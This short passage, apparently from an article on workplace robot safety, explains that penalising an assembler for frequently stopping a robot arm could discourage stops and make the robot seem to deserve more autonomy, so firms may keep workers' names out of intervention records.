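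Firms also have a practical reason to keep intervention records out of performance reviews. Suppose the night-shift assembler stops the arm 12 times a month and his day-shift colleague stops it three times. If a manager criticises the night-shift assembler for lost production, he may start letting doubtful handovers go ahead. With fewer stops on record, the robot will then appear to have earned more autonomy. For most safety purposes, the firm can leave the worker's name out of the record.
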